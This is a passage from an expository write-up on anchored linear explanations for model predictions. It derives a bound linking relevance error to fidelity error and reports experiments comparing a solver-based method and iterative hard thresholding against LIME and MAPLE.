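Relevance error is what matters for a reason, but fidelity error is much easier to minimise because every sample counts. To connect them, let A be the set of inputs with the same weighted total as the original. Anchoring means that this total equals the model's output for the original input, so on A the two errors measure the same thing. The inputs in A contribute only part of the fidelity error, which gives

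relevance error ≤ fidelity error / P(A).

An input is in A if it matches the original on all k features. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so P(A) is at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k). The relevance error is therefore at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the fidelity error, which is the bound mentioned earlier. For five features and σ = 1, the factor is about 4.8.

The bound holds in one direction only. An explanation can have a low relevance error and a high fidelity error, so minimising fidelity error may miss some good explanations.

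Koriche and colleagues give two algorithms for choosing the weights. The first uses a mixed-integer solver, which can prove that its weights are the best for the samples but may take exponential time. The second, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error and then replaces them with the closest list that has at most k weights and satisfies anchoring. It runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee is weaker and requires more samples as σ grows.

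Both algorithms were tested on neural networks for 16 datasets, with ten inputs per dataset, five features, 5,000 samples and σ = 1. The two algorithms found almost equally good explanations. The solver proved its answer optimal for every input with up to 69 yes/no features, but for only two of the 60 inputs with 149 or more. The second algorithm averaged at most 0.15 seconds on each dataset, although it ran on a graphics processor.

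The comparison included LIME and MAPLE, another linear method that uses a random forest to decide which samples are close to the input. MAPLE often returned far more than five features, with an average of 598 on the largest dataset. LIME kept to five but did not match the model's exact output on any of the 160 inputs. It often had a lower fidelity error than the new methods because it did not have to satisfy anchoring. But its relevance error was higher than the solver's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. More samples did not help LIME, and on the four datasets used to test the effect of sample size, both new algorithms did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

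Five features were often too few for high precision. The solver's average relevance error was below 0.05 on only one of the eight classification datasets, credit approval, where it was 0.007. On the Nomao dataset it was 0.225, so on average more than a fifth of the inputs covered by an explanation received a different class.

The samples also have the same problem as the random mushrooms. Koriche and colleagues split each numerical feature into four ranges, give each range its own yes/no column, and let the columns change independently. At σ = 1, a given feature falls in exactly one range in only about 40% of samples. Their California housing data has eight such features, so fewer than one sample in 1,000 describes a possible case.
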